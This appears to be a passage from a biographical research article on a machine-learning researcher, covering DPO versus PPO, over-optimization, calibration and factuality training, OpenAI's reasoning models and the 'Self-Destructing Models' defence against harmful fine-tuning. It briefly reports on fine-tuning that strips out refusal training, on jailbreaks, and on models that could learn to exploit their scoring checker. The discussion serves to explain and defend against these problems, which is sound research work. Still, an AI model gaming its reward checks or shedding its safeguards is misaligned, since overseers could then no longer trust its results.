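The main objection to DPO is that it trains the model on a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning evaluates new answers that the model writes as it changes during training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives answer C. The data contain a single comparison, in which people prefer A to B. A model trained with DPO can reach the minimum loss by never giving B, however it divides the probability between A and C. It could therefore give C 90% of the time, even though nobody has judged C. A model trained with PPO could not, because PPO's penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives.

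The example is extreme, because real language models give almost any text some small probability. But Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. They also reported that PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming, once they had tuned it well, partly by using large batches of data. Poorly tuned PPO may explain part of DPO's early lead, though the need for so much tuning was one reason for inventing DPO. They also found that DPO improved when the preference data were closer to what the model itself would write, which developers can achieve by including some of the model's own answers.

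Another objection concerns over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training measure while its answers get worse. The original paper left open whether this would happen with DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with seven values of $\beta$. As the models moved further from the reference model, their summaries first improved and then got worse. With a low $\beta$, which penalizes this movement only weakly, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the data. Larger models were less prone to over-optimization, as were models trained with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. A model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred was only weakly related to how well it wrote,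 so developers can't rely on this accuracy to decide when to stop training.

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the example above, log-ratios of −5 and −8 would give the same loss as +2 and −1, although the model would be much less likely to give either answer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues replied that some decline is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so almost any movement away from it makes those answers less likely on average. In their tests, performance at first rose as these probabilities fell, and dropped only after they had fallen too far.

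### DPO in 2026

By 2026, the choice between DPO and PPO had become less important as developers turned to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which led to reasoning models. A correct answer is a more reliable signal than a person's preference, and harder for a model to exploit. OpenAI's Josh McGrath discussed this change in a late 2025 podcast, Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, and stressed data quality over the choice of algorithm. In a Stanford lecture, *The Post-Training Frontier*, Sharma describes DPO as simple and effective but says that, unlike RLHF, it doesn't use newly generated data. He also notes that not every task has a checkable answer.

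Reinforcement learning now also uses far more computing power. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. When Mitchell finished his dissertation in 2024, he could still describe post-training as needing relatively little computing.

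Several open training recipes still include DPO as one stage. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 applied it to written-out reasoning after ordinary fine-tuning. Nvidia combined it with a related method for Nemotron 3, and Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a version that adjusts for answer length, before a final round of reinforcement learning. In his *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model." He thinks most large labs have the engineering resources to use methods with better peak results.

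DPO is still useful partly because it can improve a model using answers that are worse than the model's own. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an experiment with a model that scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning it to imitate a slightly weaker model lowered the score to 70.3%. Using DPO instead to train it to prefer that weaker model's answers to those of a much weaker one raised the score to 81.5%. The difference between the two answers seemed to matter more than the quality of the better one. The Olmo 3 team used this idea, though they ran into practical problems, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

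### Asking a model how confident it is

In 2023 Mitchell also worked on factual accuracy with Katherine Tian, then a Harvard undergraduate. They shared first authorship of two papers, the first on calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, so users know which answers to check.

Pre-trained models often assign well-calibrated probabilities to their answers, but RLHF tends to damage this calibration because it rewards a model for concentrating probability on the answer people like best, even when other answers are also plausible. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked the model to write down the probability that its answer was correct.

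They tested this on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. For comparison, they estimated each model's underlying confidence by asking the same question ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. The table shows calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy (lower is better). "Stated" means the model gave four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most likely.

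| Model | Trivia: repeated | Trivia: stated | Science: repeated | Science: stated | Misconceptions: repeated | Misconceptions: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion) | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

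Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case. Asking for several answers often made a large difference. When ChatGPT gave only one answer, its error on the science questions was 0.234, hardly better than before. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the models to reason step by step first did not help.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right. On the trivia and science questions, Llama 2's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its underlying confidence did. The study also covered only short factual questions, not reasoning or longer texts.

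### Training models to make fewer factual errors

The team ended that paper by suggesting that a long text could be checked by breaking it into short questions. Six months later, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to create preference pairs for DPO without human labels. Human fact-checking is slow and expensive. In earlier research, professionals needed about nine minutes to check one short biography.

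The method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. GPT-3.5 breaks each answer into separate claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951."
3. Software scores each claim and averages the scores for each answer.
4. For every pair of answers, the one with the higher average becomes the preferred answer, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.

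The team tried two ways of scoring claims. In the first, a small language model checks whether Wikipedia supports the claim. In the second, which needs no reference text, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question and a language model answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers are "cello", the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello scores 0.9. The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also lead to answers such as "basketball", which would make the model look uncertain about his instrument.

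The tests covered biographies of 59 people and questions about 50 medical conditions, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own version, trained with RLHF.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
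|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO with confidence scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Llama 2 models trained with Wikipedia scores had a 58% lower share of incorrect claims than Llama 2 Chat in biographies and a 40% lower share in medical answers. Training with confidence scores also reduced errors, but the models made slightly fewer correct claims than after ordinary fine-tuning. This method was less reliable on the older Llama 1, where the average number of errors in medical answers rose from 6.31 to 6.88. The confidence scores always came from Llama 1, so the Llama 2 models did not learn from their own confidence.

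The same Wikipedia checker provided both the training scores and the test results, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To test for this, the team paid people to check answers from the Llama 1 models. The share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. The models' writing became less conversational. The team did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters.

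Later research suggests that a model's accuracy depends on more than whether its training examples are true. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on questions about facts it already knows well makes it more accurate, while fine-tuning on facts it barely knows makes it get questions wrong that it could otherwise answer. The experiments used questions and answers, not preference pairs, but they give developers a reason to consider what a model already knows when they choose its training data.

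## Work at OpenAI and public statements on AI safety

Mitchell joined OpenAI after finishing his PhD in June 2024. His exact start date is unclear, but he was working there by December, when the company released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. The dblp bibliography lists him as one of many co-authors on the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety testing.

OpenAI's credits for o1 list Mitchell as one of the "contributors" to the research on reasoning. This group is larger than the 21 "foundational contributors" and 47 "core contributors" listed before it. The credits list the safety teams separately, and Mitchell is not listed on any of them.

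During OpenAI's launch broadcast for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, Mitchell said he worked on post-training for the o-series "along with lots of other folks", according to Coconote's transcript, *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*. In June 2026, the Stanford IRIS Lab's alumni list still described him as a research scientist at OpenAI. It is not clear which of the company's later models he has worked on.

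A 2026 job advertisement for one of OpenAI's post-training teams, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, mentions coding, operating computers, coordinating several agents, factuality and following instructions. Mitchell also included factuality and following instructions among the aims he set out in his 2024 talks, though the advertisement does not mention him.

### How OpenAI trained its reasoning models

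OpenAI (2024) says in the o1 system card that it trained the models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. DPO, by contrast, trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs.

OpenAI has not published its full method, but a simple textbook version shows how reinforcement learning works on a problem with a checkable answer. The model writes $n$ attempts, $y_1$ to $y_n$, at a problem $x$. Software gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

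$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write everything in the correct attempts, including the reasoning that came before the answer. It then makes new attempts and the process repeats.

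Because nobody has to write examples of good reasoning for the model, it can learn strategies that its developers did not plan. At the launch, two of Mitchell's colleagues showed the model solving a problem from a mathematics contest. It first wrote a program to try every possibility, then found a neater solution and checked its answer. The colleagues said they had not trained it to simplify or double-check its work.

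OpenAI also trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools, such as a web browser and a Python interpreter, while they reason. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model ran commands on a virtual machine an average of 37 times per problem. A person would find it hard to say which of two records that long was better, but running the repaired software shows whether the bug is gone.

OpenAI also used much more computing power to train o3 than o1, more than ten times as much according to one of the researchers at the launch. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that performance kept improving as it scaled up reinforcement learning, much as it had with pre-training in the earlier GPT models.

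The version of o3 that OpenAI released was cheaper to run and less tuned for benchmarks than the one it had previewed in December 2024. The researchers warned that some scores might differ slightly as a result, but they thought the released model was better for everyday use, partly because it would answer faster.

OpenAI's reasoning models can also consider the company's safety policies before they respond to a risky request. OpenAI credited this with better resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), but warned in the o1 system card that more intelligent models bring greater risks. Before the o3 launch, an internal advisory group reviewed tests of the two new models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the models' system card, OpenAI concluded that neither reached its "High" threshold in any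 of these areas. These are the company's judgments and are little evidence of Mitchell's own views.

### The o3 launch

Mitchell and Brandon McKinzie, who worked on reasoning with images, gave the first demonstrations at the launch. McKinzie uploaded a poster from a 2015 physics internship and asked o3 to find its main result and compare it with recent research. The poster did not contain the result because McKinzie had not yet calculated it. The model detected the omission, estimated the value from one of the poster's graphs and looked up newer estimates online. McKinzie said the same work would have taken days.

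Mitchell wanted to show that o3 could be useful "even if you're not literally a researcher in particle physics." He had turned on ChatGPT's memory feature, which gave o3 some information about his interests, including scuba diving and playing music. He asked it to read the news and teach him something he probably didn't know but would find interesting. He also asked for a graph he could use in a blog post.

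The model combined the two interests and found research in which scientists recorded the sounds of healthy coral reefs and played them through underwater speakers at damaged ones, which encouraged coral and fish to settle there. It then plotted some data and wrote a blog post with citations. For this single request, the model used memory, web browsing, data analysis and a writing tool, without Mitchell having to choose each one.

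Mitchell said he learned of this research while preparing the demonstration, so he had evidently tried the request beforehand. The demonstration shows how the tools could work together, but not how often they would succeed.

Two weeks after the launch, Mitchell and McKinzie discussed o3 in an interview on the No Priors podcast, *O3 and the Next Leap in Reasoning* (2025). The topics included reinforcement learning, why tools help a model make better use of extra thinking time, whether general-purpose models will replace specialized ones, and how models will advance.

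### Academic papers after the move

Mitchell's academic output fell after he joined OpenAI. The dblp bibliography lists eight preprints in 2023 and six in 2024, including the o1 system card, but only one in 2025 as of late November. The papers that appeared after his PhD continued his Stanford research, and Finn co-authored each of them. Work on at least one began before he left Stanford.

That paper, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, came out in September 2024, but ML Anthology also lists a version at a workshop of that year's ICLR conference, which took place in May. Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct an overconfident model. A model gives each possible next token a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

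$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. For two options with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. The usual method applies one temperature everywhere, while the adaptive version varies it. The paper follows Mitchell's work with Katherine Tian on the calibration of models trained with RLHF, but it adjusts the model's probabilities directly instead of prompting the model to generate a confidence estimate.

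Another paper, *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, appeared in December 2024. It deals with adapting a model to users' preferences at the time of use, without retraining it.

The 2025 preprint, whose first author is Anikait Singh, also concerns differences between users. It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *FSPO: Few-Shot Optimization of Synthetic Preferences Effectively Personalizes to Real Users*. Ordinary preference training combines many people's choices, so a model may learn to suit the average person. Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) instead trains a model to adapt to one person from a few examples of that person's choices. If someone has twice preferred a short answer to a long one, the model should keep its next answer short. This is a form of meta-learning, the idea behind much of Mitchell's early work. Collecting enough choices from each of many real people would be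 expensive, so Singh and his co-authors trained on synthetic preferences. They found that the models could also personalize their answers to real users.

### Self-destructing models

Mitchell did his most direct work on AI misuse while at Stanford. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues looked for a way to release a model openly while making it hard to adapt for harmful purposes. Henderson and Mitchell contributed equally.

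Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can fine-tune it, and this can undo a developer's efforts to train the model to refuse harmful requests. One person had already fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, many of them hateful, and set it to post there. Safety filters in open software are even easier to remove, since a user can delete a few lines of code. Keeping the parameters secret avoids the problem only until they leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did in 2023.

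Henderson and colleagues therefore wanted a model that would give an attacker no advantage over starting from scratch. They measured the advantage on a harmful task as

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big).$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, $f$ is a way of fine-tuning, and $M$ measures performance on the task. The first term is the best result the attacker can get from the released model $\theta$, and the second is the best result from a network with random parameters $\theta_r$. If the released model reached 80% accuracy and the random network 65%, the advantage would be 15 percentage points. A self-destructing model succeeds if this advantage is zero or less on the harmful task and the model stays useful for other tasks.

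Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), reverses the usual purpose of meta-learning. MEND used meta-learning to make a later change to a model succeed, and MLAC uses it to make one fail. Each round has three steps:

1. The software simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps.
2. It measures the copy's error on that task after each step, $\ell_h^{(k)}$, and the original model's error on a task it should still do well, $\ell_d$.
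3. It changes the original model to reduce $\ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell_h^{(k)}$, which lowers the error on the useful task and raises the attacker's error.

The simulated attacker also improves during training, by learning a better step size and a better starting point for the part of the network that gives the final answer. When a task has only two possible answers, a model can get the highest error by always choosing the wrong one, but an attacker could then just swap the answers. To close this loophole, Henderson and colleagues found the best simple correction to the attacker's outputs before measuring the error.

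They tested MLAC on professional biographies with BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The useful task was identifying a person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender. Gender identification stood in for more dangerous uses, such as a government searching texts for members of a persecuted group. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a random network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples.

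The attacker tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and could choose between them using the full evaluation data, which gave the attacker a generous advantage. The researchers repeated this search six times. With every amount of training data tested, the attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with a random network. An older method, which removes information about the harmful task without simulating fine-tuning, offered essentially no protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for MLAC, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000.

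The protected model could still learn to identify professions, and it needed fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny. But MLAC had already trained it on that task, so the comparison was not fair. The experiment did not show whether a protected model would remain easy to adapt to useful tasks its developers had not anticipated. Allowing such adaptation is one of the main reasons for releasing a model openly.

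Matching a random network is also limited protection, because an attacker with plenty of data may be able to train a random network successfully. The experiment did not test whether MLAC would make this more expensive. An attacker could also reset parts of the protected network, but would lose some of the benefit of pre-training. Developers have to know which task they want to block and collect data for it, and collecting that data can be risky. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to find ways around some of these defenses.

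### Views on AI policy and risk

*Self-Destructing Models* also contains the most detailed discussion of policy in Mitchell's published work. Henderson and colleagues argued that export controls on AI chips could make it harder to train large models but would do little to stop people from adapting an existing one, which can require only an ordinary laptop. Licenses that forbid harmful uses only work if someone can identify violators and act against them, possibly in another country. Offering a model only through an online service gives its developer more control, but an attacker can switch to an open model if one is similarly capable.

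They still considered these measures useful because each makes misuse harder. They also saw benefits in open models, including for safety research. They worried that repeated misuse could lead regulators to restrict open releases, and hoped that better technical protections would give governments other options. Five authors took this position jointly, when open models were much less capable than they are now.

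Mitchell also co-wrote *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) with 22 others, including the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The report is weak evidence of any one author's views because it has so many authors.

Mitchell's own opinions are clearer in his dissertation, where he calls for stronger oversight. He is not known for public statements on the probability of an AI catastrophe, when AI might reach particular levels of ability, or specific AI laws.
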